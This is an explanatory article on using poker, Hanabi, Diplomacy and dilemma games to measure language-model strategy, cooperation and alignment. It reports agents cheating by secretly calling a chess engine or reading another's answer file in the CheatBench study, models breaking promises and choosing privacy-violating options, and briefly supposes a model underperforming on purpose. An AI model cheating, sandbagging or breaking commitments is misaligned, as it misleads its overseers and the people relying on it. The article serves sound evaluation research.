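# Card and tabletop games as tests of AI alignment, cooperation and strategic reasoning

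## What a game testbed is and what it records

A game testbed measures how players behave in a game. It consists of the game, the software that runs it, the players admitted, and the rule that turns their play into scores. Researchers have tested AI systems this way for decades. Most of the players are now language model agents, which are large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that receive the state of a game as text and answer with a move or a message. The games include chess and poker, as well as Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score, and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances that any player may break. Besides whether a system wins, a testbed can show how it treats a partner, whether it keeps a promise, and whether it cheats when cheating would help.

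### One turn

Kuhn poker is small enough to follow in full. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one card from a three-card deck of Jack, Queen and King. The third card stays face down. The first player either checks, which adds nothing to the pot, or bets one more chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet must match it or fold, and folding gives the pot to the other player. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

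Suppose the first player has checked and a language model in the other seat holds the Jack. *Board Game Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) describes software that handles turns like this one. The software runs on *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), a library of games released for research on learning systems, which holds the full state, meaning both cards and every bet. The software sends the model a text description of only what it may see: its own Jack, the check, the two chips in the pot, and a numbered list of legal moves, here 0 for check and 1 for bet. The message also instructs the model to reason before choosing. A parser then extracts the chosen number from the reply, and the library checks that the move is legal and updates the state. The software logs the move, the model's stated reasoning, any illegal attempt and the chips won or lost. These steps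 repeat until the hand ends.

Results depend heavily on how the game is translated into text, and a model that plays poker well may still do badly because of the prompt. The sample prompt that Cipolina-Kun and colleagues print for this situation names the game but doesn't give its rules, so the model has to know Kuhn poker already. The prompt requires a reply of only 0 or 1, but a few lines later it requires a reply only in a structured format with two fields. It also seems to mislabel the seat. The library numbers players from zero, so whoever answers the opening check should be Player 1, but the prompt addresses Player 0.

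The prompts are part of what engineers call a scaffold, which also includes the memory, tools and code placed around a model to help it play. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the scaffold a harness and defines an agent as the model plus the harness. A game score therefore measures the model and harness together, and the same model can score differently with a different harness.

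### The parts of a game

*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) proposes a formal description of games that suits a testbed well because it keeps track of who saw what. The paper uses Kuhn poker as an example.

| Part | Meaning | In Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Whoever chooses moves | Two players, plus a "chance" player that deals by fixed odds |
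| States | Everything true of the game at one moment | Both cards and the betting so far |
| Observations | What each player learns, split into private and public | A player's own card is private; checks and bets are public |
| Legal moves | The moves open to a player in a given state | Check or bet; after a bet, match or fold |
| Transitions | How moves lead to the next state | A check passes the turn or ends the hand; a fold ends it |
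| Payoffs | What each player gains or loses | One or two chips, won from the other player |

Six deals and five possible betting sequences make thirty complete games. A player who holds the Jack and sees the opponent check cannot tell whether the opponent has the Queen or the King, so two different states look the same to that player. Game theorists call this imperfect information. Chess and Go don't have it because both players see the whole board.

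Separating private from public observations fills a gap in the extensive-form game, the classical model from 1953. That model groups together the states that the player about to move cannot tell apart. It leaves out what the other players know while they wait to move, and whether everyone knows that everyone knows it. Scoring deception requires this information, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knew it was false. The log therefore has to show what each player had seen before speaking.

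Games fall into families according to their payoffs, and Lanctot and colleagues give the standard definitions. In a zero-sum game, such as Kuhn poker, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. In an identical-interest game, such as Hanabi, all players receive the same payoff. In a general-sum game, the payoffs can add up to any total. Mixed-motive games, in which players gain by cooperating but also have reasons to act against one another, are general-sum games, and most questions about promises and betrayal arise in them.

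### Three properties as measured quantities

A game testbed measures strategic reasoning by comparing a player's result with a standard. For small games the standard can be an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. At equilibrium in Kuhn poker, the first player loses one eighteenth of a chip per hand on average, because moving first gives information away. A model that moves first and loses only that much to an equilibrium opponent has therefore met the standard. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to newly generated two-player betting games with hidden information. On 27 games with known solutions, frontier models earned the equilibrium value and weaker models fell short of it. For unsolved games, the standard has to be a strong program or a pool of other players.

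Cooperation is the joint result that a player reaches with a partner. In Hanabi that is simply the team's score. In a mixed-motive game the joint and the individual result can separate, and the public goods game shows how. Each of N players starts with an amount E and puts some part c of it into a common pool. The rules multiply the pool by a factor a, larger than 1 but smaller than N, and share it equally, so that player i ends with

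E − cᵢ + a(c₁ + … + c_N)/N.

In a simple two-player public goods game, each player starts with 10, and whatever they contribute is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. If both give everything, each ends with 15. If neither gives, each keeps 10. If only one gives everything, the giver ends with 7.5 and the other with 17.5. The best joint total is 30, but each player earns more by holding back, whatever the other does. A testbed that logs only individual winnings would rank the free rider first. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats cooperativeness (a preference for joint outcomes) and competitiveness (a preference for relative advantage) as separate traits. An agent can be high on both, as in team sports, or on neither.

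Alignment is harder to quantify. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as AI systems that act consistently with human intentions, social norms and ethical constraints. No game can cover all of that, but a game can include a forbidden or harmful option that gives the player an advantage, and count how often the player takes it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with chess and Go. An agent has to win from a favourable position against another model, and is expected to choose its own moves. A configuration file it can access contains the address of a game engine, and calling that engine counts as cheating. The rate of bluffing in poker would not measure the same thing, because bluffing is within the rules.

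In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) instead give models stories in which one of the choices is harmful. In one story, two companies release competing language models, and each month each company chooses whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. If only one does, it gains 75% of the new users; if both do, the market shrinks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting but both do worse when both defect. Across several such stories, nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, took the moral option between 7.9% and 76.3% of the time.

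Backmann and colleagues report a morality score and a payoff score, which add up to roughly 100% for every model. This is because the payoff score compares each move with the replies that have the highest and lowest payoffs, and the reply with the highest payoff is always the harmful one. The payoff score is therefore the morality score reversed. Comparing the results with a neutral version of the games is more informative. GPT-4o-mini cooperated 32.8% of the time without a moral story and 76.3% with one.

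### Can and tends to

Romero and colleagues put the difference between capability and propensity plainly: a capability is what a system can do, a propensity what it tends to do. Strategic reasoning is mostly a matter of capability and alignment mostly of propensity, while cooperation needs both. The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model of test scores, in which the chance of success on a task rises with ability and never falls:

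P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only between a lower and an upper limit:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ)),

where A scales the peak to 1. Too little of a tendency can hurt as much as too much.

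In Kuhn poker, the equilibrium strategy after an opponent checks is to bluff one time in three when holding the Jack, which cannot win a showdown. If a player never bluffs, every bet reveals a King, and the opponent learns to fold the Queen. The opponent can also profit from a player who always bluffs, by calling every bet with the Queen.

Suppose a model holds the Jack in this spot a thousand times and never bets. It may not have worked out that bluffing can be profitable, which would be a lack of capability, or it may avoid deceptive moves that it understands, which would be a propensity. The log would be the same in both cases. One way to tell is to instruct the model to bluff when that is profitable and see whether it can. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list confusing capability with propensity among the common faults of existing propensity measures, and built deliberately easy questions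 so that a lack of ability would not affect the results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. A model that performs badly and loses a game may still have the competence to play it well.

### What a score is evidence for

A score has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence about construct validity. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, and following a format can itself be hard for a model, as the contradictory poker prompt suggests.

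*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested whether 12 models could convert won endgames in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, into checkmate against an engine, over 8,568 recorded attempts. The models chose the right first move more often than they went on to win. A benchmark that scored only the first move and called the result "endgame skill" would therefore have poor construct validity. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly describe models that can correctly predict an opponent's next move when asked, yet fail to adapt to it in play.

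*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats two checks from measurement theory as the core of construct validity. Tests of the same property should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from tests of other properties (discriminant validity). Shadarevian and colleagues' ranking gives some evidence of both. It predicted strength on games outside the original set, even after they controlled for a ranking of general capability.

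A result has external validity if it holds outside the setting that produced it. An agent that leaves the hidden chess engine alone, for example, might not leave a colleague's answer file alone when the task is protein design. Phan and colleagues tested both kinds of task, among others, and found that agents that rarely cheat in one category can cheat frequently in another. An accurate score for an agent's honesty at chess can therefore be misleading as a measure of its honesty in general.

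### From one game to many

For most of the field's history, researchers built each system to play one game well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Poker added the problem of hidden cards. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists poker studies from 2015 to 2019 and describes poker as the main focus of the field's attempts to approximate equilibria. Researchers then turned to games that reward more than beating an opponent. The Hanabi Challenge introduced a benchmark for cooperation in 2019, and in 2022 Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy by combining a language model with a planning system. Like the earlier systems, Cicero could play only the game it was built for.

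General language models can attempt any game that someone can describe in words. GameBench, a 2024 benchmark of nine board, card and social deduction games, tested GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Cipolina-Kun and colleagues report that even the best models often did worse than random play. TextArena followed in 2025 with more than fifty text-based games and a live ranking. By 2026, frontier models had improved enough to play solved betting games at equilibrium value, and *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) tested models on the board game Risk under time pressure. Nobody trains a general model to win at Kuhn poker, and researchers now study its play as a sample of how it reasons and behaves elsewhere.

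### The case for games and the basic worry

The rules of a game are fixed and written down, so a researcher can say exactly which moves were open to a player and, in a solved game, what each was worth. The software also records every hand, so if a model announces that it holds the King, researchers can check the log instead of relying on a judge's guess. They can deal the same cards a thousand times, swap the seats, or change one sentence of the instructions and run everything again. If a model betrays its ally in Diplomacy, it does no harm outside the game.

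One worry about game testbeds is that they restrict what an agent can do. Lanctot and colleagues define a game as having a finite set of actions, with the player choosing from the legal ones at each decision. The Kuhn poker prompt, for example, offers two actions. Outside a game, an agent seldom receives a numbered list, and much of what matters about its conduct involves options that nobody wrote down, such as asking what the instructions meant, declining to take part, or finding a route that the designer never considered. The chess environment in CheatBench allows more than chess moves because the agent can also open files, but its designers still chose which opportunity to cheat to include. As Phan and colleagues point out, a low score there means only that the agent did not take the opportunities they had planned.

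## Choosing a game for the property to be measured

It is tempting to pick a well-known game first and decide afterwards what its scores mean. A tester who works in the opposite order, from the property to the game, is less likely to end up with a score that several different skills could explain. The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the property, for example cooperation.
2. List what a player with that property would do, and what a player without it would do instead. A cooperative player might spend a turn helping a partner, or turn down a personal gain that would cost the group more.
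3. Find the games that make this conduct possible, profitable and visible.
4. Compare the games that are left on practical grounds such as cost and luck.

The third step rules out most games, because the rules must allow the conduct being tested, the payoffs must reward it, and a scorer must be able to tell it apart from other conduct in the log. Chess, for instance, has no move that helps a partner. The payoffs must reward the conduct even when the tester hopes the model will refrain, because declining to betray a partner shows little if betrayal would have gained nothing. Sometimes the tester has to add something to the game to make the conduct visible. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) requires models to write down what they think other players know or intend whenever someone gives a hint, and scores these statements separately from the cards, so a team that plays the right card for the wrong reason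 gets credit only for the card.

### Information and incentives

What players can see and how their payoffs relate largely determine what they can do in a game and what they gain from it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that players can cooperate only when their interests are shared or mixed. Games can be sorted into six types by whether interests are shared, opposed or mixed and whether information is open or hidden.

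| | Shared interests | Opposed interests | Mixed interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open information | (none of the games discussed here) | Chess | Diplomacy |
| Hidden information | Hanabi; Codenames with one team | Poker; Codenames with two teams; Werewolf | Bargaining over items whose value to each player is private |

In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited supply of hints to help one another play cards in order. In Codenames, one player sees which words on the table belong to the team and gives a one-word clue to help a partner guess them. Codenames is purely cooperative when played with a single team, while adding a second team introduces an opponent.

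Diplomacy and Werewolf fit the grid less neatly. Everyone can see the Diplomacy board, but the seven players negotiate in private and write secret orders that they reveal at the same time. In Werewolf, a few players secretly work together to eliminate the others one by one, while the whole group debates and votes on whom to expel. Players on the same side share interests and the two sides' interests are opposed, but most players don't know who is on their side.

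The open, shared cell is empty because one player can plan for the whole team when everyone sees everything and wants the same result. The game then becomes a one-player puzzle, unless the players have to move at the same time without talking.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites a classification of simple two-player games in which the vast majority involve common interest or mixed motives, rather than the purely opposed interests of famous games like chess and poker. When the paper came out, research on multi-agent systems nevertheless focused more on conflicting interests.

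### What else could produce a high score

| Game | What a high score would suggest | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Planning several moves ahead | Recall of openings and well-known positions |
| Poker | Inference about hidden cards and well-judged bluffing | Good cards, or a weak opponent's mistakes |
| Hanabi | Working out what a partner means by a hint | Careful card counting, or a partner with identical habits |
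| Codenames | Predicting how a partner will read a clue | A good sense of which words go together, with no thought for the partner |
| Diplomacy | Building alliances and judging whom to trust | Tactical skill at moving armies |
| Werewolf | Deceiving others, or catching those who deceive | Fluent talk, or a place on the stronger side |

Factors other than the property being measured can have a large effect on scores. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had the model Grok-3-mini play one five-player Hanabi deal ten times under each of several prompts. The team averaged 12.2 points out of 25 with a minimal description of the game, and 16.1 with a prompt that listed what each card could still be, gave strategy advice and asked for probabilities. The cards and the model were the same, so help with bookkeeping and strategy accounted for nearly four points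 (about three if one leaves out a single early loss under the minimal prompt).

Codenames scores also depend on how much risk the players take. In the single-team results of *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024), o3-mini's clues targeted 3.4 words on average and GPT-4o's targeted 1.5. Pairs of o3-mini lost more often than pairs of GPT-4o (19% of games against 16%), but their wins took fewer turns (6.1 on average against 7.8). Which pair ranks higher depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalizes a loss, which has little to do with understanding a partner.

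### Failure with and without a motive

In a game of purely shared interest, no player gains by defecting, so the tester can look for the cause of a team's failure in the players' conventions and reasoning. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives a clear example from a small version of Hanabi with three colours and a single life. GPT 5.2 held a red 1 that the team needed and a yellow 1 that was useless because another was already on the table. An earlier hint had marked the yellow card as a 1. Gemini 3 Pro then hinted at 1s again, which pointed to both cards, and expected GPT 5.2 to play the red card because it was newly marked. GPT 5.2 reasoned that a hint points only to useful cards and played the yellow one, so both models lost. Human Hanabi players widely follow the convention that GPT 5.2 assumed, known as Good Touch, but Gemini 3 Pro had not followed it.

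In a mixed-motive game the same log would be ambiguous. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of a football team whose players start to receive a bonus for each goal they score. Before the bonus, a player who shoots when a pass would have been better has presumably misjudged the chance, but afterwards the player may have judged it correctly and wanted the money. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) summarises earlier theory that separates information problems, where players fail because they know too little, from commitment problems, where they cannot rely on one another to do what they said. Hanabi can produce only information problems.

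A player who refuses to cooperate isn't necessarily greedy. In a stag hunt, cooperating gives the highest payoff if the others cooperate too, but a player who doubts they will does better by playing safe. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes coordination failure from direct defection and free-riding. To find out which of the three a model is prone to, a tester needs to use more than one mixed-motive game or vary what the model knows about its partners.

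Shared payoffs guarantee that no player gains points by defecting, but a model could still play badly on purpose, for example to appear less capable than it is.

### Practical criteria

A game can't distinguish between players who all reach the maximum score, so it must leave room to improve on current scores. Hanabi seems to do so, since the best models that Ramesh and colleagues tested averaged about 15 to 18 points, against a human baseline of about 18 to 23 for experienced players. Those models date from 2025, so a tester should run a current one before relying on the gap. The gap can also come from the set-up. An earlier benchmark reported 6 points for DeepSeek R1 in two-player games, but Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 for the same model with a simple prompt.

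The cost of testing models on a game depends on how long its matches are and how much luck affects the results. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) gives figures for ten games on Game Arena, a Google DeepMind and Kaggle platform where language models play one another. A poker match has 100 hands, takes about 258 model calls per side and costs roughly $35. A bargaining match takes about four turns per side and costs around 56 cents. Poker also needs more matches, since the cards can favour the weaker player. The platform's target for each pairing and seat order is 100 matches in poker and 20 in most other games. Poker made up a fifth of all matches but 72.5% of the spending.

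The number of players affects both which behaviors a game can test and how difficult it is. Two players can make promises to each other, but an alliance against another player requires at least three. In Hanabi, the best models tended to score lower in games with more players, so two-player and five-player results are not comparable.

Free conversation lets players promise, persuade and lie. Chess and poker can be played without it, Hanabi and Codenames restrict it, and Diplomacy and Werewolf depend on it. The more freely players talk, the more their scores depend on fluency and the harder it is to establish what they promised. Limiting players to a fixed set of messages avoids both problems but also removes most ways to mislead without lying.

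Familiar games come with human records and strong programs to compare a model against. They also have customs, and books of advice that the model may have memorised. A model trained on text about Diplomacy, for example, will have learned that the game's players expect to be betrayed. Newly generated games avoid these problems, but they have no human baseline until somebody pays people to play them.

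### Skill profiles

A tester who combines several games into a suite also has to check that they don't all test the same thing. Plomecka and colleagues do this in two layers. They first record facts about the rules, such as what players can observe, whether chance plays a part and how the payoffs relate. Experts then rate how much each game demands of six skills, from 0 (absent) to 5 (defining). Fifteen AI research scientists, none of them authors of the paper, rated the games they knew, and the average ratings form the game's profile. Six of the ten profiles, rounded to one decimal place, are enough to show the method:

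| Game | Planning | Tactics | Spatial | Uncertainty | Social | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Checkers | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Four in a Row | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Poker | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Bargaining | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Word Association | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

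Checkers and Four in a Row are near duplicates, since their ratings differ by no more than 0.3 on any skill. The suite has a gap in language (the last column), because only Word Association, a game like Codenames, demands much of it. The next highest language rating is 1.1, for Bargaining. The gap also affects the models' profiles, which Plomecka and colleagues compute by weighting a model's results in each game by that game's ratings. Claude Opus 5 has no current results in Word Association, so its language score comes entirely from games that hardly need language.

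The ratings are judgements about what a game demands, and models may find different things hard. Chess and checkers have similar profiles, yet Claude Opus 5 won all four of its checkers matches against GPT-5.6 Sol and lost all eight at chess. So before dropping a game that looks like a duplicate, a tester should check whether models also rank similarly in both games. Some profiles are also based on very few raters. Three experts rated Coin Game and four rated Dark Hex, and their agreement was only 0.44 and 0.34 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

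The method has a larger gap for questions about alignment, because all six dimensions are capabilities. The social dimension covers bluffing, deception and cooperation together, so poker and bargaining get nearly the same rating. Only the first layer, which records facts about payoffs, distinguishes them. A tester interested in what models tend to do could add columns to that layer, such as whether a player can make a promise and whether a player can gain by breaking one. Plomecka and colleagues ask for more mixed-motive games and more games with several parties.

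### A worked example: keeping a promise when breaking it pays

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model keeps its promises when it would gain by breaking them. The conduct to look for is a stated commitment followed by a private choice, where the choice that breaks the commitment pays more. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, define the temptation in a form that a tester can calculate before any model plays:

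Γ = (best payoff available if the others keep their promises) − (payoff from keeping one's own).

If Γ is never above zero, the game cannot show whether a model resists temptation.

Hanabi can't test whether players keep promises when tempted to break them. The rules allow hints about cards and no other messages, so players can't make promises. Adding a chat channel wouldn't help, because if a player announces one move and then finds a better one, the whole team gains from the change and nobody has a reason to object. A broken promise would be either a mistake or an improvement, and a perfect record of kept promises wouldn't show that a player can resist temptation.

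Poker fails for a different reason. A player can say "I'll fold if you bet", and breaking that promise can be profitable. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they don't bind the sender or directly affect the payoffs. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) recounts that cheap talk can carry information when the players' interests are sufficiently aligned. But two-player poker is zero-sum, so a sensible opponent ignores the promise. Breaking it is a bluff and betrays no trust, so a model with excellent character might play the hand the same way as a model with none.

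The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with talk does much better. Before each round, both players state what they will do. For example, each player might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. With these payoffs, Γ is 5 − 3 = 2 if both promise to cooperate. The log records the promise and the move in a form that a program can compare.

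Repeating the game, though, can remove the temptation to break a promise. If δ is the chance that another round follows, and the partner never cooperates again after a betrayal, keeping every promise earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average and breaking the first earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Breaking it earns more only if δ is below one half. At δ = ¾, keeping promises earns 12 points and breaking them earns 8, so even a purely selfish player would keep its word. At δ = ¼, keeping them earns 4 and breaking them earns 5.33. A tester who used only long games would mistake such a player's self-interest for honesty. Running both long and short games helps distinguish the two, because a player that keeps promises only for future gains should stop when δ falls below one half.

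The Prisoner's Dilemma is short and inexpensive to run, and luck plays no part in a round's payoffs. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) provides a human comparison. It paired people with either a language model or another person in an indefinitely repeated version of the game, with messages before every round. The game's main weakness is its familiarity, since it is one of the most discussed games. To reduce this problem, a tester can change the story and the payoffs, or use another game with the same structure.

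Choosing that other game takes care, because similar-looking games can give players different incentives. Shi and colleagues listed every possible set of promises in six one-round games. In the public goods game, every profitable broken promise leaves the group worse off. In the El Farol Bar game, where going out is fun only if fewer than half the players go, no profitable broken promise leaves the group worse off. For example, a player who promised to stay at home and then goes to a half-empty bar harms nobody. A model that breaks its promises in the El Farol Bar game might well keep them in the public goods game.

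Shi and colleagues also assigned the promises to the models and told them to maximise their payout. Assigning promises gives every model the same incentives to break them, but a model may treat words it didn't choose as less binding, and breaking a promise can look like following the instruction. The nine models broke 56.6% of the promises on average, which leaves enough room for the test to register much higher or lower rates. A tester interested in propensity should drop the instruction and let models make their own promises in part of the test.

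Diplomacy also passes, because players make promises constantly, breaking them often wins territory, and the software records every order. But the promises are in free prose, often vague or conditional, so somebody has to judge whether an order broke one. The tester also can't calculate Γ, because the value of a betrayal depends on how six other players respond over the rest of a long game. Diplomacy does allow conduct that a two-player dilemma can't, such as promising the same province to two allies. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) studies a related conquest game in which language models negotiate, and notes that repeated talk over a long game lets players learn who is reliable and form alliances accordingly. For this question, the tester should start with the repeated dilemma, where the value of each broken promise is known, and then use Diplomacy to see whether the same models behave similarly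 when they have to negotiate with several players at once.

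## Building the environment and keeping the game unfamiliar

After choosing a game, a tester has to write out its rules, program it, and decide what each player sees and remembers. Any of these decisions can change a model's score. The tester also has to consider whether the model already knows the game from its training data, since recalling good play is easier than working it out.

### From rule text to log

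The tester first writes the rules as text for the model. A short text may leave out something the model needs, while a long one tests reading as well as play. In the 50 generated betting games that Shadarevian and colleagues used, the rulebooks range from about 8,600 characters to almost 39,000. Llama 3.3 70B fell further behind as the games got bigger, by 0.51 chips per game for each standard deviation of size. When the researchers controlled for rulebook length, that figure fell to 0.20, so part of what looked like poor play in complex games may have been trouble with long instructions. With the same control, Qwen 3.5's figure rose from 0.23 to 0.57. Bigger games tend to have longer rulebooks, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

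The language of the rules matters too. *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) introduced TCG-Bench, a trading card game with matching rules in English and Arabic. Qwen3-32B followed the required answer format 89.2% of the time in English and 76.8% in Arabic, so some of its difficulty in Arabic came from formatting. The size of the gap in wins is unclear because a chart shows the model winning 21.5% of games in English and 11.2% in Arabic against the same opponent, but the full results table lists 17.5% for both.

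Next, the tester decides what each player sees. The software should show players everything the rules entitle them to and nothing more. Leaks can be indirect. For example, if a player spends a chip to peek at a card in secret, an opponent who can see that player's chips can tell that something happened. Information about the opponent also affects scores. Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against fixed programs, sometimes with the program's strategy printed in the prompt. Models earned 0.72 chips more per game when they could read the strategy than when they played the same deals without it.

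The software can also list the legal moves, which makes the game easier. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the formal rules of 35 games and checked their answers against a simulator. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted the next game state without error in over 95% of cases, but was less reliable at listing every legal move. Testers should therefore leave out the list if they want to know whether a model understands the rules, but should probably include it if they are interested only in strategy.

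The software then has to read the model's reply, and Alrashed and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. Their strict parser accepts only a legal move between two markers, and otherwise plays a random legal move. Their soft parser takes the last legal move anywhere in the reply and allows small spelling differences. Against one opponent, Qwen3-235B won about 20% of games with the strict parser and 33% with the soft one, so the strict score partly measures formatting. The soft parser can pick the wrong move, because the last one in a reply may be one the model has just rejected.

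A player needs memory to learn about an opponent. In Shadarevian and colleagues' tournament, every match is a single deal, and models see what they could have observed so far in that deal but nothing from earlier ones. This keeps the deals independent, but it gives models almost no chance to adapt to their opponents. In one three-card game where everyone knows who holds the Queen, GPT-6 Astra bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which called with the Queen every time, and each bluff lost six chips. A player with memory could have noticed that Llama always called and stopped bluffing.

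A random seed is a number that fixes the shuffle and other chance events, so the same seed produces the same cards. Shadarevian and colleagues play each deal twice with the seats swapped, which gives both models a turn with the better hand. A model's answers can still vary when the seed is fixed. When the researchers sent a model the same prompt again, it repeated its answer between 88% and 97% of the time, depending on the model.

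For this reason the log should contain each model's full reply and settings as well as its moves. Shadarevian and colleagues found during the project that a bug in their parser could turn a legal answer into a random move, which would look like a bad decision by the model in a log of moves alone. They fixed this bug and an error in how one session displayed the rules, then reran 45 affected matches with the original seeds. They excluded another 21 matches. They kept 58 that they couldn't rerun, after checking that leaving out these 58 changed no rating by more than about 0.01 chips.

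### What a famous game tests

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a game's strategy or test material. For example, a model may play a published chess opening from memory, then play badly once the position is new. Changing the starting position or reshuffling the cards helps only a little, because the published advice still applies.

Alrashed and colleagues tried to measure how much exposure can help. They further trained SmolLM3-3B, a small model, on 2,000 examples of expert play in their game mixed with 8,000 ordinary examples, and its win rate rose from 16% to 30%. A little practice can therefore greatly improve a score, but the result doesn't show that the model memorised anything. It may have learned to play better in general, or just to answer in the right format. A version trained only on the 8,000 ordinary examples would have made the comparison clearer.

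One way to check for contamination is to ask a model whether it recognises the game. *OmniGameArena* (2026) showed a model screenshots and asked it to name each game and describe how it works. The model recognised many of the games in existing benchmarks and could explain their mechanics, but it did much worse with games the researchers had built. But failing to name a game is only weak evidence that it is unfamiliar, because a game with a new design can still use old rules.

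Another approach is to change the names in a game's rules, because a model that reads the word "rook" may assume that the piece moves in straight lines even when the rules are different. Świechowski and colleagues replaced the names with numbered placeholders, unrelated words such as "chair" and "forest", or random strings, while keeping the game's logic the same. If a model's score drops after renaming, it was relying on the names. But names also help people and models keep track of ordinary rules, so a drop doesn't prove that the model had memorised the game. A steady score doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a model might recognise chess from its structure.

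### Private cards and machine-written games

TCG-Bench publishes its game engine but keeps the 30 cards used for its leaderboard private. The engine includes the turn order, the winning conditions and three types of card. Champions stay on the table and attack, spells work once, and tricks respond to events. Anyone can study the engine or practise with a separate public set of cards, but the best way to use the private cards depends on their unpublished effects. If the private cards leak, the maintainers can replace them without changing the engine.

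The cards can't be kept completely secret, because the prompt has to tell the model what they do. Testing a model that runs on a company's servers means sending the card descriptions to that company. Replacing the cards would also make scores harder to compare over time, as the results of Alrashed and colleagues suggest, although they claim scores would stay comparable. Qwen3-235B won about 33% of games with the private cards and 19% with the public ones against the same type of opponent. A new private set could change scores just as much, so the maintainers would have to retest some old models whenever they replaced the cards.

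Testers can avoid relying on secrecy by producing new games whenever they need them. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, asked OpenAI's o1 to write 1,000 two-player games and then program them, which cost $1,162 in total. Their benchmark, gg-bench, contains the 126 games that passed several filters. The researchers removed games that crashed, never ended or had too many possible moves. They also trained programs to play each game against themselves, and kept a game only if one version of its program could beat another more than 80% of the time. Language models then played against the losing version, so the researchers knew a better player could win.

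In 2025, models without extended reasoning won 7% to 9% of these games and reasoning models won 31% to 36%. When a model chose an illegal move, the software prompted it again.

The filters changed what the benchmark tests. Number games rose from 20.3% of the original games to 36.7% of the final set, while combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%, probably because their winning conditions are harder to program. Verma and colleagues also played 10 of the 126 games by hand and found that the code matched the rules, apart from some details that o1 had set in advance. This check is reassuring but limited, because if one game in ten were faulty, a sample of ten would include no faulty games about a third of the time.

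A new game can also have a well-known solution. In Isolation, one of the gg-bench games, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, and nobody may claim a square next to one already taken. A player who cannot move loses. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves on the other side. This strategy is common in puzzle books, so a model could have learned it in training and use it to win a game it has never seen.

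### Drawing games from a generator

Shadarevian and colleagues' generator, GENSTRAT, builds two-player betting games from ready-made modules, such as dealing, betting, moving chips between players, peeking at a hand and swapping cards. Each module contains code and a description of its rules, so the software can assemble a rulebook by joining the descriptions of the modules it has used. For gg-bench, by contrast, o1 had to write a game's rules first and then the code to match.

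The modules form phases, such as a betting round or an auction. A phase graph determines the order of the phases and can include loops and branches. For example, a game might have an extra round only when a player holds a pair. The generator draws the graph at random, then chooses details such as the deck, the size of the hands, the betting order and the final scoring. A complexity setting from 0 to 1 controls how often it adds complicated features, and games at the low end resemble Kuhn poker. One seed and a record of the settings are enough to rebuild the game. A separate seed controls the shuffle in each match.

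Many random combinations make poor games. The generator therefore plays each candidate 2,000 times with random moves and rejects it if any of the following is true:

- Players make more than ten moves each on average.
- One seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner.
- More than 40% of the conditions in the rules almost always hold or almost never do (more than 85% or less than 15% of the time).
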